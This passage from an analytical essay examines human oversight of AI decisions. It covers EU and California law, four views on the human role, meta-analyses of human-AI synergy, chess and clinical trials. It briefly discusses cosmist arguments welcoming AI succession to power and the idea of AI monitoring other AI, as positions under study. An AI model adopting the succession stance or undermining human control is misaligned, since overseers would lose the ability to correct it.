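Competitive pressure remains despite this reply. A clinic that gives doctors six minutes per order has higher costs than one that gives them 90 seconds, and both can advertise that a doctor reviews every decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose out to those that don't. Good oversight may therefore survive only if the law imposes it on every competitor.

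### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Article 14*, based on the text as amended in July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains. The wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that they must be able to:

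- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The list covers information and the power to stop, but it doesn't mention time, so an overseer who knows all about automation bias may still have only 90 seconds per case. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise the Act for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems. They argue that this focus doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of automation bias.

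None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

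Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. This is close to the human hearing defended in the second argument. The word "solely" limits the protection, because an organisation may try to avoid the rule by adding a human reviewer, even one who approves every decision.

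California has taken a similar approach to employment. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in October 2025 as "overly broad" (Elletson, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower one, SB 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). The law becomes operative on 1 July 2027.

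If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, for example by consulting the employee's work or interviewing witnesses. The employer can't use the system's output if the reviewer finds it misleading or can't corroborate it. The employee must receive a written notice that names a person to contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. But the law doesn't give her a right to have the employer reconsider the decision.

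The reviewer may also corroborate the output using the same data that produced it, which is a weak check if the data are wrong. The law doesn't define "primarily", and employers and employees are likely to dispute its meaning in court, according to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. But once someone shows that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, although courts can order further remedies.

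Another California measure, AB 1979, covers a case closer to that of the imaginary clinic. It bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A model that only advises the doctor would comply. It is less clear whether a clinic could let the model treat patients unless a doctor objected within fifteen minutes, since her silence might mean that she agreed or that she never looked.

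## Where the four views disagree

Supporters of the four views disagree less often than the names suggest, partly because they write about different things. Cyborgists mostly discuss research, advocates of replacement discuss work in general, and cosmists discuss the distant future. Advocates of human authority discuss both today's decisions and the long run. Few of them say what would change their minds, so most of the last column in the table below is inferred from their arguments.

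| View | What people contribute | For how long | Why the human role matters | What would weaken the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgism | Direction, while the model supplies knowledge, speed and ideas | Until powerful agents take over, or longer if people coordinate to stop them | For its results: safer and better research | Steering adds little, or the model steers too |
| Cosmism | The work of building a successor | Until the successor exists | For its results: a greater being | The successor would be no better than people, by whichever standard the cosmist uses |
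| Replacement view | Labour that machines can't yet do | The short run | For its results: output | People with AI keep pace with AI working alone |
| Human-authority view | Someone to answer for decisions, hear appeals, correct machines and refuse orders | Indefinitely, for certain decisions | Partly for its results, partly for itself | Other arrangements protect people equally well |

Only the human-authority view values human decision-making partly for its own sake, and its supporters hold it for different reasons. Some want doctors to check a model because doctors catch its mistakes, and they should change their minds if doctors turn out not to catch them. Others think a defendant is entitled to be sentenced by another human being, which they can consistently believe whatever the research finds about error rates.

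### When the person judges better

If the doctor in the imaginary clinic diagnoses heart infections more accurately than the model, supporters of all four views can agree that she should decide. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to assist workers for as long as its abilities are limited. Kees and janus would want her to steer regardless of who is more accurate, although they wrote about alignment research, so applying their view to a clinic is an inference. Most cosmists would presumably agree too, since wanting a successor one day is no reason to prefer a worse diagnosis now, but this is also an inference because they never discuss such work.

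They would disagree about what to do with the doctor's corrections, each of which gives developers an example for training a better model. An advocate of replacement would presumably collect as many as possible. Cyborgists fear that developers will use such records to automate the steering. An advocate of human authority might welcome the better model, provided that the doctor still made the final decision where it matters. So their agreement may last only as long as she has an advantage over the model, and some of them would like that advantage to end quickly.

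### When the model is more accurate but the choice depends on values

Suppose the infection has damaged one of the patient's heart valves. Surgeons could replace the valve now, or the clinic could try antibiotics alone. The model predicts the outcomes better than any doctor there. In this invented example, it correctly puts the risk of death at 10 per cent with surgery and 15 per cent with antibiotics, and the risk of a disabling stroke at 12 per cent and 2 per cent. If death counts as a loss of 1 and a disabling stroke as a loss of w, the expected losses are

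surgery: 0.10 + 0.12w

antibiotics: 0.15 + 0.02w.

The two are equal when w is 0.5, so a patient who considers a disabling stroke more than half as bad as death should choose antibiotics, and one who considers it less than half as bad should choose surgery. More accurate predictions of death and stroke wouldn't help the clinic find out which kind of patient it is treating.

An advocate of human authority would let the patient choose the value of w. A doctor who used her own value would take that choice away from him just as a model would, so it isn't enough that some human decides.

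Barnett and colleagues don't discuss whose values should count in such a choice. Their view would allow a machine to ask the patient what he cares about and then do everything else, since his answer would take only a few minutes. Cyborgists would probably worry about how the machine asked. They object that a trained model's preferences are hidden, and those preferences could affect which risk it mentioned first or how it described life after a stroke.

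The cosmist Richard Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people have more control over their own lives than over humanity's long-term future, and that it is appropriate for them to work towards their own goals. He wanted change to be voluntary, and he asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. His remarks suggest that he would let the patient decide on the treatment. Verdon, who judges the future by how much energy it captures, has no such obvious reason to care what the patient prefers.

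### When the model is better and faster on every measured count

Suppose the model diagnoses more accurately than the doctor, works faster, costs less and gives explanations that patients rate more highly. *Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post from the ACS research group, describes how a field might reach this point. In a "human period", people clearly outperform AI. In a "cyborg period", people and AI together outperform either alone. In an "AI period", which the post says chess and Go have entered, the human contribution is negligible or harmful.

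A commenter on the post explained how adding a person could do harm. A doctor's advice might be much worse than the AI's in 99.9 per cent of cases, with no reliable way to identify the exceptions. In 10,000 diagnoses, the doctor would then have the better answer in 10. Even if she recognised and improved all 10, wrongly overriding the AI in 1 per cent of the other 9,990 would make about 100 diagnoses worse.

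An advocate of replacement would remove her. A cyborgist's choice would probably depend on the kind of machine. *Cyborgism* points out that making Wikipedia more accurate makes it more useful without making it more like an agent. Kees and janus might therefore accept a program that only classifies scans but object to an agent that orders tests and revises its own plan for weeks, even if the agent made fewer mistakes.

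Cosmists could take either side, though this is again an inference. Daniel Faggella's test for a worthy successor requires wisdom as well as power, according to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. A diagnostic program falls far short of that test but can still diagnose, so a cosmist can decide whether to use it on the same practical grounds as anyone else.

Advocates of human authority have to say which decisions are important enough to keep. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favour of AI tools under human control, argues that people should be "deeply and centrally involved" in what a system does and should not delegate key decisions. Dario Amodei accepts automating specific tasks but not government. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compares governance by AI to autocracy. He doubts that autocrats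 make better or faster decisions, and thinks that even if they did, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

On this argument, the model's results could justify automating the diagnosis but not the government. The difficult decisions fall between the two. An office that decides benefit claims performs a specific task, but it also exercises state power over people who may have no other income, so Amodei's distinction doesn't settle who should decide those claims. An advocate of human authority would also ask what the office had failed to measure, such as whether claimants could get a wrong decision changed.

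### Agreements that the labels hide

Cyborgists and advocates of replacement can both expect agents to outcompete people. Kees and janus thought this would happen unless people coordinated to prevent it. Barnett and colleagues think such coordination fails whenever a technology offers large and quick advantages. One of their examples is the United States' attempt in the 1990s to restrict strong encryption, which collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

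Sutton makes a similar prediction from the cosmist side. In the interview with Patel, he argued that succession by AI, or by people whom AI has augmented, is inevitable for four reasons:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

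The fourth step is the most doubtful, because people also get power from votes, armies and inherited wealth, and the cleverest people often have little power. Dean Ball makes the same prediction in *The Silent Consensus*, but as a future he doesn't want. Someone's forecast about competition is therefore weak evidence of which of the four views they hold.

Their advice differs much more. Kees and janus wanted to avoid shortening the time left before agents take over, Mechanize wants to speed up automation, and Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession. Some of this difference comes from beliefs about facts. In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger thezvi attributes the decision of Mechanize's founders to start the company partly to what he considers mistaken beliefs that AGI is relatively far off, that the problems are remarkably easy, and that faster development doesn't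 make them harder. He also says they don't mind outcomes that he minds very much. Evidence could change their beliefs about AGI without resolving this disagreement about outcomes.

A cosmist and an advocate of human authority can both want people to make the important decisions now. The cosmist may think that no existing machine is worthy of taking over. They would disagree if a worthy one appeared. Some advocates of human authority would still refuse to hand over control, while others might accept a handover that people freely chose through a legitimate process. Sutton's wish for voluntary change puts him closer to this second group than his talk of inevitable succession suggests.

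Sutton also agrees with an enthusiastic commenter on *Cyborgism* that humanity isn't really in control now. He pointed out that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons. The commenter, thinking of nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics, wrote that "you can't lose what you never had". The commenter hoped that working closely with language models would help humanity act more deliberately, while Sutton concluded that people should recognise the limits of their control and avoid feeling entitled to a future that suits them.

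Sutton's answer doesn't remove Patel's worry about so much power passing so quickly to beings that people don't fully understand. If most people have little say over the future, that may be a reason to give them more, and they could still lose something by giving up the say they have.

People who want humans in control may also disagree about what to build. *Keep the Future Human* would allow a very capable system assembled from AI and ordinary software, as long as no single part came close to AGI and people could monitor how the parts worked together. Cyborgists might reject it because they think a system that does an agent's work is probably an agent, however it is built. *Being Against Handoverism* describes the views of the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. If the monitoring systems have their own preferences, they add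 the kind of hidden influence that cyborgists want to keep out.

### What evidence can settle

Three of the disputed questions are factual, and studies of people working with AI can help to answer them.

**Does the person improve the result?** Researchers can test for synergy, and finding it would support both cyborgists and those advocates of human authority who rely on people to catch errors. The same commenter on *Cyborg Periods* proposed a test that accounts for cost by asking how a $1,000 project budget should be split between people and AI. In an AI period, moving even one dollar from AI to people would make the result worse.

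The two tests can produce different results. Another reader of the post doubted that people had become useless in chess, citing a claim that people working with chess engines still beat engines alone. Someone guessed in reply that spending the person's share of the money on more computing power would help more. If both were right, adding a person would improve the engine's play but would be a worse use of the money than adding computing power.

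**Does the person slow the work?** Researchers can test this by timing the whole job with and without a person, including any time later spent repairing mistakes. The replacement view depends heavily on the result. A long delay would strengthen the case for removing people, but it wouldn't trouble someone who accepts slower decisions in order to have a person answer for them.

Researchers can test whether the person really decides by looking at cases in which she and the model disagree, or by giving her different information and seeing whether the outcome changes. If her judgment never affects the outcome, she has no effective authority. Cyborgists and advocates of human authority would then not have what they want, even if the results were excellent. Advocates of replacement would see another reason to stop employing her.

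The Cosmist view depends less on these answers, because studies of today's work can't show whether a future machine would be conscious or wiser than people.

No study can settle whether human direction matters apart from its results. Two towns could have residents who are equally healthy, rich and content. In one, the residents elect a council, argue with it and sometimes vote it out. In the other, an AI makes every public decision, and the residents cannot change it. Someone who cares only about health, wealth and contentment has no reason to prefer either town. Amodei's argument implies that the residents of the second town have lost something important. Someone could count self-government as one of the results, but would then have to decide how much health or wealth it is worth. A survey could show how many people would prefer the first town, but not whether they would be right to accept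 worse hospitals to live there.

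## Whether a human decision-maker improves the result

A person who reviews an AI's answers improves accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This is hard when the AI is already accurate, because most of the changes she could make would replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### The override condition

Let e be the AI's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its right answers that she spoils. Out of all cases, she corrects a share h × e and spoils a share f × (1 − e), so her review helps only if

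h × e > f × (1 − e).

Consider an AI that decides 1,000 cases with an error rate of 0.10. It gets 900 right and 100 wrong. If the reviewer's h is 0.30 and her f is 0.05, the number of right answers after her review is

900 + 0.30 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 900 + 30 − 45 = 885.

This reviewer has some skill, since she is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. She still makes the result worse because there are nine right answers for every wrong one.

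Her review does no harm as long as f is at most h × e / (1 − e). With h fixed at 0.30, this limit falls quickly as the AI improves.

| AI's error rate | AI's right answers in 1,000 | Errors she corrects | Largest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 800 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 0.10 | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 950 | 15 | 1.6% |
| 0.02 | 980 | 6 | 0.6% |

If the AI's error rate fell to 0.02 and she still changed 5 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, she would add 49 errors. There would be only 20 errors to correct, so she would make the result worse even if she caught every one. In practice h would probably change too. It would fall if the AI's remaining errors were in cases that people also find hard, and rise if they were strange mistakes that anyone can spot.

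*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves an equivalent condition for yes-or-no decisions. When the AI is more accurate than the person alone, and the pair always keeps an answer on which both agree, the pair achieves synergy if and only if more than half of the person's overrides are right. The doctor in the earlier example fails this test because only four of her thirteen overrides were right. A clinic could apply the test to its own records if it eventually learned the correct diagnoses.

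Campagner and colleagues also give counts from seven clinical datasets. Clinicians diagnosed each case alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. The researchers simulated the AI in five of the seven datasets. The values of h and f below follow from the counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | h | f | Largest tolerable f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20.0% | 16.3% |
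| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 9.9% | 9.4% |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

Clinicians did better with AI than without it on all seven tasks, but they outperformed the AI alone on only three. On those three, clinicians working without AI were already more accurate than the AI, though only slightly for spinal X-rays. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI alone.

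The four failures came mostly from clinicians trusting the AI too little. On those tasks, there were 1,339 cases in which clinicians kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right, and 169 in which they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. These counts fit less well with the explanation Campagner and colleagues give, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

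*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found a similar loss of accuracy when people judged whether statements were deceptive. With help from a model that was 90 per cent accurate, they were right only 76 per cent of the time, so they must have rejected at least about 16 per cent of its correct answers. They did so even though the researchers had shown them information about the model's accuracy and confidence.

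### What hundreds of experiments show on average

A few studies can't show how often people improve on AI, so researchers have pooled many in meta-analyses. Experiments measure performance in different units, such as the share of scans read correctly or the marks given to an essay. To compare them, researchers use Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average scores in two conditions divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far individual scores tend to lie from the average. Hedges' g also includes a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 points, and a g of −0.5 means a loss of 5.

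*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis used 370 effect sizes, each a comparison between these conditions. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

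Those experiments mostly used older AI that classified images or made predictions, so their result might not have held for language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, they pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people did better with AI than alone (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score about 5 points higher than people alone, and 3.5 points lower than the better of the two alone.

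The average loss means that someone who knew in advance whether the person or the AI was better would, on average, have got a better result by using only that one. In some experiments the person was better, so the loss supports the replacement view in cases where the AI is better and the measured score covers everything that matters.

The estimate of synergy is less secure than the estimate of augmentation. Most researchers who study generative AI never test it alone, so the −0.35 figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments. Researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks where they expect it to do well, which would make synergy look rarer than it is. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant. The augmentation estimate has a different weakness, which is that smaller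 experiments reported larger gains. This can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

The results also vary widely, and more than 90 per cent of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences, not chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular clinic or office. Most of the experiments were short compared with a working life, and the pooled figures don't show what happens to people's skills, or to an organisation's performance, over months or years.

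For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched the literature, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. They also had a model from another developer check random samples. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the inclusion decisions, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. The researchers acknowledge that different models may make the same mistakes, and that nobody has yet done a large independent audit.

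### Who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and two co-authors, who gave people the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

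| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The people identifying birds raised accuracy from the AI's 73 per cent to 90, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. On the hotel reviews, people introduced more errors into the AI's answers than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain both results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

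Part of the contrast comes from the definition of synergy. When the person is stronger than the AI, the pair only has to beat the person's unaided score, so synergy and augmentation are the same comparison. When the AI is stronger, the pair has to beat the AI's score, which is harder for a person who starts out below it.

In the 2026 analysis, people gained a great deal from generative AI when it outperformed them, but not when they outperformed it. A theoretical paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), describes one way a weak AI could make a person's decisions worse. If the AI relies largely on information the person already has, its agreement adds little evidence. A person who treats that agreement as an independent opinion becomes too confident in what she already believed. In the model, this can happen only if more than half of the information overlaps and the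 AI is weak.

A team of people and AI can outperform either alone, even when the AI is more accurate than the people. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), such teams answered questions. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and a randomly chosen AI got a little over half. Picking the best AI on the team for each question with hindsight would have got about three-quarters right. The teams got 81.7 per cent, so they must have found some correct answers that no AI on the team had offered. But only 7.7 per cent of their final answers differed from both of the AI answers they received. These people contributed mainly by choosing the right AI answer, and occasionally by rejecting both.

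### Deciding, creating and dividing the work

The 2024 results also varied by type of task. On decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, which were open-ended, the combination did slightly better (g = 0.19). MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives classifying deepfakes and forecasting demand as examples of decision tasks, and summarising social media posts and generating images as examples of creation tasks.

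The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not. The estimate of that gain was based on 34 effect sizes and had a confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.48. Vaccaro and colleagues had hoped that generative AI would produce more synergy in creative work. The later analysis shows that generative AI has not produced synergy on average across all tasks, but it may still produce gains in creative work.

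They suggest that creative work combines inspiration, which people can supply, with routine content, which AI can produce. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The results are therefore mainly evidence about AI as an adviser, and much weaker evidence about the steering that cyborgists propose.

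Dividing the work can produce synergy without any overrides. Imagine a job with two independent parts, both of which have to be right. A person gets the first part right 90 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent, while an AI manages 70 and 95 per cent. The chances of getting the whole job right are

person alone: 0.90 × 0.60 = 54 per cent

AI alone: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5 per cent

person on the first part, AI on the second: 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent.

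Dividing the work between a human and an AI can improve the result only if the parts are separable and somebody knows who is better at each. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate parts in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is consistent with either a gain or a loss. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation and more synergy than those without. This result is more encouraging but still exploratory, because the analysis tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

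One way to divide cases is to let the AI decide when it is confident and pass the rest to people, who then need to correct the answers it would have got wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that showing people a model's two most likely answers helped them less on those questions than on the ones the model had right. Across 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's own answer was right, and by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, when it was wrong.

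Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer until the person has given her own, and then combine the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares one such procedure with giving one person the AI's advice, across ten data sets. One person and the AI judge the case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than advice. People who had already made up their minds rarely switched to the AI's answer even when it was right, whereas the second person tended to confirm it in such cases. The procedure was no better at filtering out the AI's errors, but the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases, so confirming it more often improved accuracy overall.

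Human judgement can improve a result even when the person is a poor final decision-maker. For example, a hospital might use a doctor's independent diagnosis as one vote in a procedure that decides the final diagnosis. The doctor would have some effective authority because her vote could change the result, but she would have less formal authority than a doctor who makes the final decision. An advocate of human authority who wants her to answer for the decision might find this procedure unsatisfactory, however accurate it is.

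### Learning when to trust the AI

Participants in these experiments often had little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, people attended one session with no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out which of their answers were right. Only ten of the 74 papers provided this feedback. People who never learn the right answer have little basis for deciding when to override the AI, so the experiments may underestimate what an experienced user could do.

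The evidence that feedback improves synergy is suggestive but weak. Average synergy was −0.17 in studies without feedback and +0.12 in studies with it. A model that averages over several assumptions estimated the difference at 0.34, with a plausible range from −0.01 to 0.69. The data were only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback made a difference as if it made none.

The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was −0.31 with explanations alone and +0.30 with explanations and feedback. Feedback may let people check whether a persuasive explanation is reliable. But the positive figure comes from only 24 effect sizes, and its range includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for other reasons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary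 feedback directly.

They also looked at how people changed during three of the studies. People who received useful signals gradually learned to side with a better-performing AI. This would reduce f and improve the result, but someone who learns only to agree with the AI can at best match it. To beat it, she also has to learn which of its answers are wrong.

Learning to recognise the AI's mistakes becomes harder as the AI improves. If it errs in 2 per cent of cases, a person who judges 30 cases has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no errors (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). She would need hundreds of cases, with prompt and accurate feedback, to learn what its mistakes look like. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, or never find out. Practice might lead to better results than those in the meta-analyses, but the conditions in which people learn best are often missing where decisions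 matter most.

### Errors that cost more than others

Counting right and wrong answers treats all mistakes alike. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer of an early version of the 2024 paper objected to this, arguing that people supervise algorithms in high-stakes work because they fear rare, serious failures, not because they expect a better average. The reviewer added that even an error rate of 0.1 per cent could cripple a software system. In the published version, Vaccaro and colleagues agreed that it may be worth keeping people who prevent rare but very undesirable errors, even if the AI is more accurate on average. They suggested that researchers weigh mistakes by how serious they are.

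The override condition can include costs. Let C be the average cost of an AI error that the reviewer corrects, and D the average cost of an error that she introduces. Review then pays, before counting her time, if

h × e × C > f × (1 − e) × D.

The reviewer who reduced the number of right answers from 900 to 885 corrected 30 errors and introduced 45. Her work was worthwhile if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than 1.5 times as harmful as those she introduced. If she prevented missed heart infections and caused only unnecessary blood tests, she easily met that standard.

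This is a good reason not to remove a reviewer just because she lowers the average accuracy, but it doesn't show that she catches the serious errors. She might miss them for the same reasons the AI does, or introduce serious errors of her own. Short experiments are poorly suited to finding out, because an AI that makes one mistake in 1,000 cases will probably make none in the 30 or so that a typical participant judges.

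### Teams of people and computers in chess

Chess shows how the useful human contribution can change as machines improve. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) recounts that in 1998 Kasparov introduced "advanced chess". Players of this form consult chess programs (engines) during the game. The engines were meant to check tactics while people supplied strategy and long-term plans. In the later "freestyle" form, teams could include several people and several engines. Kasparov observed that managing the engines skilfully could make up for being weaker at chess.

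*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that teams of people and machines outperformed both the best people and the best machines in freestyle chess tournaments between 2005 and 2008. The players said they had found areas where they were better than their engine, even though the engine was stronger overall.

Those results are nearly twenty years old, and engines are now far stronger. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far ahead, a person has fewer chances to improve its moves but can still spoil them. In the override condition, e is now very small. The freestyle tournaments therefore can't support the claim by a reader of *Cyborg Periods* that people with engines still beat engines alone.

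Shoresh tested whether human-like play could still help in principle by simulating teams of two programs, one that imitated human players and a strong engine that had learned by playing against itself. The simulations showed considerable potential for synergy, but they included no people, and a real player would still have to recognise the positions in which her own move was better. There is little direct evidence on today's players. Of 84 lines of chess research from 2023 to 2026 that Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped, only seven evaluated synergy between people and AI.

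In a 2023 study, Sebastian Krakowski and colleagues compared ordinary chess tournaments with tournaments for engines and for teams of humans and engines. Once strong engines were involved, skill at ordinary chess predicted success less well, and skill at selecting, configuring and tuning engines mattered more. A person with this skill can affect the result by deciding which engines to run and how to set them up, even if she doesn't choose any moves.

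## Studies of clinicians, consultants and lay users

Pooled results show that people with AI often do worse than the AI alone, but not why. A doctor might reject the model's correct diagnosis, accept a wrong one, or leave out the symptom that would have changed its answer. Trials that follow people through particular tasks can sometimes distinguish between these explanations.

### Doctors working on written cases

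Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran an early and much-cited trial in late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and Google, and the other half had only the usual resources. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. They always decided what to submit, whether or not they had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the whole answer.

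The doctors' median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the interval ran from 2 to 30 because the researchers ran the model only three times.

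Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors might have done better with training in how to write prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial didn't measure why the doctors failed to benefit. They may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. The 92 per cent figure somewhat overstates the model's ability, because clinicians had already interviewed and examined the patients and summarised the findings. Goh and colleagues warn against treating the result as support for diagnosis without a doctor.

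In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) used the same cases and scoring scheme to test a more structured way of working. They gave 70 doctors a customised version of GPT-4 and showed them how to paste in the entire case. One group could consult the model from the start. The other answered first, then pasted in the case and their answers, and the model compared its own assessment with theirs. Doctors in both groups submitted the final answer.

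Doctors who consulted the model first scored 85 per cent on average. Those who consulted it second scored 75 per cent before seeing its assessment and 82 per cent afterwards. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract, but 87 per cent according to its results section. The paper reports no significant difference between the AI alone and the assisted doctors, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so this is weak evidence that they were equally good.

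In the second group, consulting the model raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from the doctors looking at each case twice. To get an independent second opinion, the researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced its analysis.

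The assisted doctors came much closer to the AI's score than those in the 2023 trial did. Pasting in the whole case may have helped, because the model received every fact the doctor had. But the trials also used different prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't show how much the pasting contributed.

Access to a model alone can help too. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing patients, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. The gain was much larger for beginners in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3 per cent of the students with a model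 got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. Students who can't recognise a disease can gain this much by copying a good answer, so the result doesn't show that they could judge the model's advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested judgement more directly by giving some bad advice to 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. Each doctor completed 16 questions, giving 736 paired decisions in total. The invitation didn't mention that the model's answers or citations would be wrong for some questions. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when it was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested a voice assistant that made suggestions during the consultation, also reports a sign of overreliance.

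### Patients in Kenyan clinics

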